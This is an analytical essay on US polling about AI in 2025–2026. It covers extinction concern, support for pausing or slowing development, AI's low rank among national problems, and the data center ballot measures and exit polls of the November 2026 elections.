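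When YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction, AI was not among the top three answers, which were nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent). A British survey asked people to list three likely causes in their own words, and about 9 percent listed AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The low figure for AI "going rogue" in Anthropic's survey fits this pattern, since respondents had to flag a harm before rating it.

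### A distant belief or an answer on the spot

People who call themselves concerned may believe that the danger is real but far off, and rarely think about it. Or many of them may have had no opinion until the pollster asked, and then formed one from whatever came to mind, as Zaller's model describes. The difference matters for action because a campaigner could hope to persuade people with a real belief that the danger is closer than they thought, while people who improvised an answer may soon forget it.

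One test is to ask the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this in 2026 with 1,241 people, about four months apart. It did not ask about extinction, but it did ask whether AI's impact on the United States over ten years would be positive or negative, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.64. Suppose a share p of people give exactly the same answer both times, and the rest answer at random with the same overall spread. The correlation is then simply

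r = p

so 0.64 would mean that 64 percent had a fixed opinion and 36 percent were guessing. But the same correlation could arise if everybody had a fairly steady opinion and reported it a little carelessly. For comparison, the correlation for how often people used AI, which ought to be easier to report than an opinion, was only 0.66.

That result supports the view that people have real opinions about AI in general. It is weaker evidence that they have real opinions about extinction, which they have less occasion to think about. The calculation covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because Annenberg left out anyone who answered "not sure", the people most likely to have no opinion.

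YouGov surveyed different people each time, so its series can't show whether individuals changed their answers in the way Converse described, which can happen even when the totals are steady. The totals did move somewhat. Concern fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023), and to 36 percent in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov found 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June, and concern reached 45 percent in spring 2026. With samples of about 1,100, a 6-point change between two surveys could just about be chance, but the 10-point fall after April 2023 and the later 9-point recovery are too large for that.

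The April 2023 survey came soon after an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, called for a pause in AI development. Concern later fell, as one would expect if news of the letter had produced much of it, but never below about a third of the public. The share who were very concerned moved even less, staying between 16 and 19 percent in every survey for which YouGov published it separately. This may be the closest these data come to identifying a group with a settled fear of extinction, although nobody has shown that the same people were very concerned each time.

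People's other answers fit fairly well with a belief that extinction is a distant risk. In spring 2026, 54 percent told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. But when YouGov asked about the next ten years, only 14 percent expected AI to be better than professionals at running a business, and 17 percent at writing legislation. Someone can consistently give all these answers and be concerned about extinction if they expect AI to become that dangerous only after those ten years.

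Answers about other catastrophes suggest that part of the concern has little to do with AI. In April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and 10 percent were concerned about all nine causes the survey listed. These 10 percent may be anxious by temperament, or they may say yes to most survey questions. But 46 percent were concerned about AI, so most of them (36 percent of Americans) were distinguishing between causes rather than worrying about all nine.

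In the same survey, more people were concerned about extinction when the question named a cause. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43 percent were concerned. Minutes later, 66 percent of the same sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should logically fear that humanity will end, so at least 23 percent of the sample gave inconsistent answers. Blue Rose Research's questions on job loss showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. YouGov also found a smaller difference in 2026, when 41 percent were concerned about any technology ending the human race and, a few weeks later, 45 percent were concerned about AI alone doing so. That difference could be chance, but the 23-point gap is too large for that, and it is the best evidence that many people work out their answer when they hear the question.

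People who know AI best answer differently from everyone else, as one might expect if people were improvising, though not always in the same direction. In 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. But in Anthropic's survey a year later, frequent users were less worried than the public about every harm. Age probably explains some of the 2023 difference, since younger people tend to use AI more, and 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned that year, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over.

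A better test would be to ask everyone who is "very concerned" to explain in their own words how they think AI would end humanity, and whether anything could prevent it. People who hold a belief should be able to give some account of it, even a vague or mistaken one. The British list is a weaker test because it shows only whether AI comes to mind. AI did not come to mind for most people, even when the subject was extinction.

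### After the warnings of September 2026

As Landymore recounts, an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Public First began interviewing for Politico within days, and Quinnipiac published its poll at the end of the month. Some of the concern the two polls measured may have been a reaction to the news.

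Other figures suggest that the warnings did little to change what people expected of AI in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than the previous April. In September, after the warnings, Quinnipiac found 53 percent. People could still have become more afraid of extinction.

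YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. Random answers would not produce that difference. It looks more like what Zaller's model predicts when political leaders take sides, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and conservatives may have followed his lead. The division is still modest by American standards. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

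About half of Americans told Politico that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. That is surprising, because 74 percent of people in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

In an older example from Britain, YouGov (2023) reported a 10-point rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, in a survey series that had run for six years. The rise came after ChatGPT became widely known and senior figures in the field signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, after another week of warnings, YouGov published a new report titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

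The evidence suggests that perhaps a sixth of Americans, roughly the share who tell YouGov they are very concerned, strongly fear extinction from AI, and that this fear has lasted through years with little news about AI as well as years with a lot. A larger group leans toward concern when somebody raises the subject, and the size of that group in a poll depends heavily on the poll's wording and the week's news. Their unease is real, but most of them probably have no worked-out belief that AI will kill everyone.

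### Slowing down or stopping

People who disagree about extinction can still agree that AI is moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. In an earlier Economist/YouGov poll, which TechRadar covered in May, 71 percent thought development was too fast. The two polls used different samples, so the lower figure in October doesn't show that people had become less concerned.

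What people want done about the pace of AI development is less clear. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found, in a poll that month, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

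Other polls found much more support for stopping, mainly because they offered fewer alternatives. When Politico gave respondents two choices, 48 percent said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent said that development should continue for its benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in October 2025 until AI is proven safe. Common Dreams reported that over two-thirds of likely voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence.

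| What the pollster offered | Poll | Share for stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, including slowing down | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 30% |
| Pause or continue | Politico, September 2026 | 48% |
| Support or oppose a six-month pause on some AI | YouGov, April 2023 | 57% |
| A pause until AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
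| A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Data for Progress, September 2026 (likely voters) | Over two-thirds |

The Future of Life Institute's own results show that people can support a policy without preferring it to the alternatives. Nearly three-quarters of the same adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Adding the support for a pause brings the total to well over 100 percent, so more than a third must have endorsed both developing AI slowly and not developing it for now. They probably wanted caution and supported each version of it. Quinnipiac's 30 percent is a better estimate of how many people prefer a halt to a slowdown, and the higher figures show how many would accept a halt.

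The arguments in a question seem to matter less than the answer options. In April 2023, YouGov tested the effect of arguments by randomly assigning each third of its sample a different question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent when the question included no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned the technology leaders' open letter and their fears, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. With roughly 330 people answering each version, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

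Mentioning what the country might lose by going slowly doesn't reduce support much either. Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll* that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14 percent put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). The questions differ, but opinion was nearly as one-sided before that month's warnings as after them.

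People can also want caution without fearing extinction. Ninety-one percent told Quinnipiac that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, 18 points more than were concerned about human survival. In the October AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was most concerned about people losing jobs to AI, including his own, and imagined self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night.

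## Where AI ranks among national issues

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but almost none name AI when Gallup asks what the country's most important problem is. The closest category in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is "advancement of computers/technology". One percent of adults gave an answer in that category in April 2026, less than half a percent did from May to July, and 1 percent did in August and September. The table shows the percentages for this category and four others through September.

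| 2026 | Technology | Cost of living | Unemployment, jobs | Immigration | War in the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Under 0.5 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| February | Under 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 20 | Under 0.5 |
| March | Under 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| April | 1 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| May | Under 0.5 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| June | Under 0.5 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| July | Under 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
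| August | 1 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| September | 1 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 7 |

The rise in August is too small to mean much. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so "under half a percent" was about five people at most, and six would have rounded up to 1 percent. Respondents could name more than one problem, and September's answers added up to 133 percent, so a fair number named a second, but it was hardly ever AI.

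### AI worries under other headings

Gallup has no heading for AI, so its coders must choose a heading for each answer. If Ruth, the bookkeeper, says "AI is going to take my job", a coder could reasonably choose technology or unemployment. A complaint about her power bill would probably go under cost of living or energy, and a parent's answer about chatbots might go under children's needs.

There is a rough limit to how much this hides. In September, jobs had 1 percent, and energy and children's needs had less than half a percent each. Even if all those answers were really about AI and all the rounding went in AI's favor, these three headings and technology would add up to no more than 4 percent.

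Any larger group of people concerned about AI could only be among those who gave broader answers, such as the cost of living (13 percent), the economy in general (11 percent) or the government and poor leadership (30 percent). Some of them may well be angry that politicians let data centers raise their bills. But a person who answers "prices" wants lower prices, and will be content if they fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

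AI is one of many issues at the bottom of Gallup's list of top problems. Job loss is among the most common worries about AI, yet only 1 percent of respondents named unemployment from any cause as the top problem in September.

### Room for more answers

People mention AI slightly more often when they can name several problems. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Of those who listed at least one, 3 percent (27 people) mentioned technology, social media or AI. The same share mentioned energy, while 14 percent mentioned jobs, 17 percent inflation and 44 percent immigration.

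In Gallup's poll a month later, 2 percent of respondents named jobs and less than half a percent named technology. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that many people have unemployment in their top five without putting it first. Far fewer have AI in their top five. If AI were the third or fourth priority of a large part of the public, more than 27 people should have mentioned it in AP-NORC's poll, especially as some of the 27 were presumably thinking of social media. However, AP-NORC's poll predates most of the turn against data centers.

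In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked 1,793 adults in an open-ended question which one issue they would most like to hear local candidates for Congress talk about (*American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey*, 2026). Two percent named technology or AI, and 27 percent gave no answer or didn't know.

The rest of the sample, chosen at random, got the same question with a list of five issues and space for another. Health care rose from 4 percent on the open question to 19 percent on the list. AI wasn't on Pew's list, and Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would have gained as much from being there. In May, 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts chose the issue Congress should make its top priority from a long list that included AI, and 1 percent chose AI. But even during a war, only 2 percent chose the conflict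 with Iran, so a serious issue can get a very small share when people choose just one from a long list.

Many people worry about AI but few make it their priority, and Pew's survey also shows whether that is unusual. The table compares the share of people who were very concerned about each economic issue with the share who most wanted candidates to discuss that issue or the closest one to it.

| Economic issue | Very concerned | Most wanted candidates to discuss it |
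|---|---|---|
| Price of food and consumer goods | 66% | 14% (cost of living) |
| Cost of health care | 69% | 4% (health care) |
| AI's role in the economy | 49% | 2% (technology or AI) |
| People unable to find jobs | 44% | 1% (jobs) |

For every 100 people who were very concerned about prices, about 21 named the cost of living. The figures are 6 for health care, 4 for AI and 2 for jobs, though the shares are small enough that rounding could change the order of these three. On this measure, AI resembles health care and jobs, and prices are the exception. Gallup found a similar pattern for energy in March 2026, when roughly a third of Americans worried a great deal about its availability and cost but almost none named it as the top problem.

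### Extinction and the top two issues

None of these polls shows whether the people who fear extinction are the ones who give AI priority. The poll by The Argument does, because the same 3,008 registered voters answered questions on both between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain reported that 27 percent thought extinction from AI likely, 6 percent put AI among their top two issues, and 25 percent did the first without the second. The remaining groups follow by subtraction:

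thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly = 27 − 25 = 2

ranked AI highly without thinking extinction likely = 6 − 2 = 4

did not think extinction likely = 100 − 27 = 73

About 7 percent of believers (2 of the 27 points) ranked AI highly, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else (4 of 73). If only believers had ranked AI highly, the share among them would have been 22 percent (6 of 27).

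Rounding makes this comparison imprecise. The 27 could be anywhere from 26.5 to 27.5 and the 25 from 24.5 to 25.5, so the overlap could be as small as 1 point or as large as 3. If it was 1 point, about 4 percent of believers ranked AI highly, roughly half the rate among other voters. If it was 3 points, 11 percent did, perhaps three times the rate among others. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because an overlap of 2 points is only about 60 people and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 2 points, as large as the difference itself.

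The poll therefore can't show that believers gave AI more priority than other voters did, though a modest link is possible. It does show that, at a minimum, nearly nine in ten believers left AI out of their top two issues.

The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Each voter could pick only two issues, so someone who thought extinction was likely but picked prices and health care may have ranked AI third. Some may also have decided that extinction was likely only when the pollster asked, as the swings between differently worded questions suggest. An opinion formed that way would have little effect on their priorities.

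### A ranking of 39 issues

Open questions are useless for ordering minor issues, since most of them get 1 percent or less. Max-diff works better. A pollster with 39 issues might proceed as follows:

1. A computer picks four issues at random and asks the respondent which matters most.
2. The respondent does this about ten times with different sets, which is enough to see nearly every issue once.
3. The pollster combines the choices of thousands of people and finds the weights that best reproduce them.
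4. Sorting the issues by weight gives the ranking.

In the usual model, the chance that people choose issue i from a set is its weight divided by the total weight of the set:

P(i) = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose the cost of living has a weight of 8, health care 5, jobs 3 and AI 1. In a set of these four issues, AI is chosen about 6 percent of the time. In a set with three other issues that also weigh 1, it is chosen 25 percent of the time.

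Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026 and found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Whether or not Blue Rose used max-diff, the model shows how AI can climb quickly in such a ranking while Gallup's figure barely moves. If AI's weight doubles from 1 to 2, it wins 40 percent of its contests against the three minor issues and overtakes every issue with a weight between 1 and 2. An open question like Gallup's is more like a single contest among all 39 issues. If their weights add up to 60, AI's share rises only from 1.7 to 3.3 percent, which round to 2 and 3. So we can't tell from Gallup's 1 percent in September 2026 whether AI has climbed further since Blue Rose's ranking.

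According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion in importance "for most voters". A ranking of averages doesn't show what most voters think, because a minority who care intensely can lift an issue above one that most people consider more important. The comparison with gas prices is probably also out of date, since the share of Americans who were very concerned about the price of gasoline rose from 34 percent in January to 56 percent in July in Pew's surveys.

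ITIF pointed out that the Blue Rose report ends by showing which messages win support for Democrats. The firm advises Democrats on AI, so a finding that the issue is rising fast is convenient for it. But the finding that AI ranks 29th is not convenient, and an issue that starts near the bottom has a lot of room to rise.

### Explanations for the low rank

Prices and war compete with AI for attention. Inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's polling for four years. In an open-ended Napolitan News Service (2026) poll of 2,000 registered voters in May, about a third of each party named the economy, while 26 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats named Iran, foreign policy or war. By Wlezien's account of Gallup's question, people name other problems more often when one problem declines. If so, more people should name AI when prices and war become less pressing.

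Gallup's monthly figures show little sign that people name AI more often as a national problem when they name the economy less. In February, mentions of all economic problems combined fell to 25 percent, the lowest of the year, but technology stayed below half a percent. Immigration rose instead, doubling to 20 percent. In August, economic mentions were at their highest, 38 percent, and technology was at 1 percent. The numbers for technology are too small to rule out a weak effect.

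People may also leave out problems that they think nobody can fix. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports that only 11 percent of Americans were extremely or very confident that the federal government could make progress on the country's important problems. But that doubt applies to every issue, so it can't easily explain why AI ranks below the others. It also doesn't seem to keep people from naming problems, since only 2 percent of Democrats had such confidence but 22 percent of them listed the environment. Fatalism could still matter for extinction, because someone who believes that AI will kill everyone and that no law can prevent it has little reason to want a candidate for Congress to discuss it.

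Better evidence suggests that people rank AI higher when asked about the future. GZERO Media (2026) described a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which asked about the next five years instead of today. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Respondents could evidently give several answers, and most weren't American, so the figure isn't directly comparable to Gallup's 1 percent. AI's rank above immigration is stronger evidence, because immigration ranks far above AI in American polls about the present. The result also fits Yeager and colleagues' experiments on climate change, in which people mentioned the environment more often when asked about the future.

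Jain argued that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. The evidence is that voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This fits the argument, but voters could have other reasons to protect factory jobs, which were a political cause long before AI.

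The parties have also done little to help voters see AI as a political issue. In July, 23 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with the Republican Party on AI policy, 22 percent agreed with the Democratic Party, and 51 percent agreed with neither. On the budget deficit, the issue with the next highest share, 33 percent agreed with neither. Two September polls had opposite results on which party had the advantage on AI. Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reported a small Republican lead in trust to handle AI in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

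When parties fight over an issue, candidates and journalists keep mentioning it, and voters who care about it have a reason to prefer one side. But party conflict doesn't guarantee that an issue will rank high. Democrats and Republicans have fought over abortion and the environment for decades, and in September 1 percent of Gallup's respondents named each as the top problem. Voter concern could also cause party conflict, if parties take clear positions only after enough voters care.

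Blue Rose offers another explanation, that voters experience AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". If so, AI could rank low as a separate issue while adding to concern about the economy. This is plausible for jobs and electricity bills, but it is harder to check than the other explanations because any answer about the economy can count as support. It also doesn't explain why people who expect extinction leave AI out of their top two issues.

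Distance in time is probably the most important of these explanations. It applies to extinction, which few people expect soon, and to job loss, which many more people predict than have experienced. Competition from prices explains the rest, since prices are a problem people face every week.

### What happens to a low-ranked issue after an event

An issue that almost no one names as the country's top problem can come to matter to voters within a month. FOX 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* noted that Gallup finished its February 2026 poll before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Less than half a percent named war in the Middle East in that poll. Five percent did in a poll that ended less than three weeks after the attack, and 8 percent did in April. The figure fell to 3 percent by July and rose again to 7 percent in September.

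A war that the country is fighting reaches only 8 percent on this question, so 3 or 4 percent would be a substantial share for AI.

Abortion is a closer parallel, because most people already had opinions about it. In 2020, 2 percent of Americans listed abortion or women's rights among the problems they wanted the government to work on, according to AP-NORC. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the country, and by December 2024 the share was 16 percent. Jain compares this with AI, arguing that polls had shown that ending Roe was unpopular but had not shown beforehand how badly it would hurt Republicans.

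By December 2025 the share listing abortion or women's rights had fallen to 4 percent, although the Supreme Court had not restored Roe. The 2024 poll came a month after a presidential election in which Democrats had campaigned heavily on abortion, so some of the 16 percent was probably due to the campaign. An event can make people care about an issue, but organizations and candidates may have to keep raising it for that concern to last.

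These examples show that a low rank can change quickly, but not how likely that is for AI, because a search for issues that rose after an event overlooks the events that changed nothing. The warnings from AI insiders in September 2026 may have changed nothing, since technology was at 1 percent in Gallup's polls in both August and September. But this is weak evidence, because Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month and probably conducted many of them before the warnings. A warning about a future harm may still move people less than a war or a court ruling that takes something away.

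A disaster caused by AI might not raise Gallup's figure for technology. The share of Americans who named an economic problem as the most important rose from 22 percent in February 2007, before the financial crisis, to 86 percent two years later. If AI put millions of people out of work, most of them would probably also answer "jobs" or "the economy", and Gallup would count those answers as economic problems. Politicians would then face enormous pressure to address AI's effects while AI itself still looked like a minor issue in the poll.

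People in politics are divided or inconsistent about how much AI matters to voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April, and only 6 percent expected AI and data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, compared with 93 percent for inflation. Yet Gizmodo's *Report on candidates for office finds AI is more talked about* described a Washington Post count in which 40 percent of races had candidates who listed AI and data centers as issues on their websites. That put AI ahead of manufacturing and only slightly behind guns. Adding a paragraph to a website takes almost no effort, and it may win over the few voters who care a great deal about AI without annoying the many who care more about prices.

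## The November 2026 elections: exit polls and local votes

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, and voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centers. Survey results differ widely on how much the issue mattered. Lundry reported that 56 percent of voters in NBC News' exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted that only 3 percent of respondents in an October NBC poll had called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country.

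The table lists the main results from the highest share to the lowest. Four come from TrueDot's October survey of registered voters, which OpenAI paid for.

| What people said about data centers | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | TrueDot, half the sample | 57% |
| A crucial or major factor in their vote | NBC exit poll | 56% |
| Candidates' positions influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | TrueDot, the other half | 33% |
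| Crucial | AP Voter Poll | About 25% |
| A crucial factor in their vote | NBC exit poll | 23% |
| What Washington should prioritize in 2027 | TrueDot | 10% |
| The most important issue in their vote | TrueDot | 3% |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC poll, October | 3% |

### Crucial, major and most important

The NBC exit poll and the AP Voter Poll agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. NBC's 56 percent combines the 23 percent who called the issue crucial with the 33 percent who called it major, while AP's figure of about a quarter counts only voters who called AI data centers crucial. The AP poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

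CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This figure may come from the same exit poll that NBC used, since American television networks have long shared the cost of a single poll, and both NBC and CBS reported that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community.

The NBC exit poll let voters call any number of issues crucial or major. Ninety percent said this of government corruption, 89 percent of the cost of living, 74 percent of the war in Iran, 73 percent of immigration enforcement and 56 percent of AI and data centers, so the average voter gave that answer for nearly four of the five issues. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reported on an AP survey question that let voters name only one issue as the country's most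 important. About 4 in 10 named the economy and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues.

It is also unclear how much of the 56 percent has to do with AI itself. Lundry describes NBC's item as "AI and data centers", while Reason and CBS News write "AI data centers". A voter who fears losing work to AI but has no view on data centers might call the issue a major factor under the first wording but not the second.

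Reason argued that even the 3 percent showed how important the issue had become, because nobody would have given that answer in 2024. This is a fair point about growth. Reason also thought that anger about data centers was adding to anger about prices, so some of it would be counted as concern about the cost of living. That could be true, but it is as hard to check as Blue Rose Research's similar argument about AI in general.

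### TrueDot's experiment

TrueDot tested how much the wording of a question affects the share of people who say data centers influenced their vote. The experiment went as follows:

1. TrueDot divided its 1,952 respondents at random into two halves.
2. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote. Fifty-seven percent said "a lot" or "some".
3. It asked the other half whether candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote at all, yes or no. Only people who said yes were then asked how much.
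4. Counting everyone in that half, including the people who said no, 33 percent reported an influence.

With halves of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so nearly all of the 24-point gap must come from the difference between the questions. The gap may even understate the effect of that difference, because the 33 percent may include people who went on to say that the influence was slight, while the 57 percent includes only those who answered "a lot" or "some".

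Asking people how much something influenced their vote implies that it had some influence, and "some" is an easy answer for people who have never thought about it. The yes-or-no question made it easier to say that data centers played no part. It may also have made the figure too low, because people who gave data centers only a little weight could reasonably answer no. The true share could be between the two results or outside them. Lundry dates the survey to October 29, five days before the election, so some of the registered voters surveyed had not yet voted and some never would.

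OpenAI needs data centers, so it benefits from a finding that few people vote on them. Random assignment makes the gap hard to distort, but adding a yes-or-no question first was much more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it.

NBC's exit poll question resembles TrueDot's direct version, since in both, people rated how much the issue mattered. If a yes-or-no question had reduced NBC's figure in the same proportion, it would have fallen from 56 percent to about 32. That is a rough guess, but nearly a third of voters would still be a large group for an issue that hardly anyone was discussing two years earlier.

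### The votes on data centers

Dozens of towns and a few larger places let people vote directly on data centers. Lundry followed these votes on Redbud Consulting's website *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which classifies each answer to a measure as either restricting or allowing data centers. For example, a "no" vote on whether a council should permit data centers counts as restricting them. By this count, the restricting side won 46 of 47 measures on November 3, with about 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes. Ohio had 21 of the measures.

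The restricting side's average depended on the type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restricting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary freezes, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
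| Rules for approving developments in general | 5 | 51% |

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, wrote that 77 percent of voters rejected data centers, but that figure is apparently the median result. The share of all votes was about 73 percent. The simple average of the 47 results, calculated from the table, was the same, so larger places voted much like smaller ones. In Morgan County, Illinois, where more than 10,000 people voted, 88 percent favored restricting data centers. In Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, 83 percent backed a ban in a partial count.

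Lundry thought it mattered whether the ballot said "data center". The restricting side averaged 76 percent in the 38 measures that used the words and 64 percent in the nine that did not. But those nine include the five general rules, which averaged 51 percent. For all nine to average 64, the other four must have averaged

(9 × 64 − 5 × 51) / 4 ≈ 80

which is higher than the average for measures that named data centers. These four may well be the rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, where about 80 percent voted to undo the council's decision to open 546 acres of rural land to data centers. Everyone in Wilmington presumably knew what the land was for, whatever the ballot said. The words seem to matter less than whether voters know that a data center is at stake.

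General rules also affect projects other than data centers, which gives voters other reasons to oppose the rules. In Grove City, Ohio, 55 percent voted to require public approval of certain large developments. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that the rule covers any project of more than 50 acres, as well as projects that use a lot of power or water, so a voter could have had a warehouse in mind. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, voters had to adopt zoning for the whole township to get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant, and only 53 percent of 627 voters supported the zoning. The side favoring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Some of them may have voted no because they disliked red tape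 more than they disliked data centers.

### Why other counts list 41 measures

Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, counted 41 data center measures on November 3 and found that voters favored limits in 40 of them. Redbud Consulting counted six more measures. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio, and in both, voters rejected all 13 proposals that would have allowed or helped data centers, so the six extra measures must all be proposed restrictions.

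Most of the extra measures are probably in Maine. Williams wrote that Ballotpedia counted three Maine towns that approved six-month data center freezes, while Lundry counted seven. Before the election, O'Connor (2026), in *Here are the Maine towns weighing data center bans*, had also found at least seven towns considering freezes. Redbud Consulting says Maine's Secretary of State does not report local questions, so a tracker has to get the results from each town and can easily miss some. The other two extra measures are harder to identify.

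Ballotpedia's total for the year is also 46 of 47, by coincidence. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reported that by November 13 voters had limited data centers in 46 measures and favored them in one. The total evidently adds Ballotpedia's 41 measures from November to six from earlier in the year, which *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) lists separately.

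The side favoring restrictions lost only once in either tally, so the choice of what to count barely changes the result. But not every measure was mainly about data centers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts a Kansas measure that prohibited a type of battery storage among the 41.

### How the measures got onto the ballot

Local measures usually reach the ballot because opponents are already organized, so the towns that vote on them are not a random sample of American towns. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia knew of in September had qualified through citizens' petitions. Local governments had referred the other seven.

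A petition can take a lot of work. Wilmington required 1,122 valid signatures, or 35 percent of the turnout in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. That implies about 3,200 people voted. Residents filed 1,529 signatures, nearly half the number of voters, within about a month of the council's decision.

In three other cities, opponents' petitions did not lead to a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not subject to a referendum. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the disputed ordinance instead of sending it to the voters. The 46-to-1 record includes none of these cities, although some people in each cared enough to start a petition.

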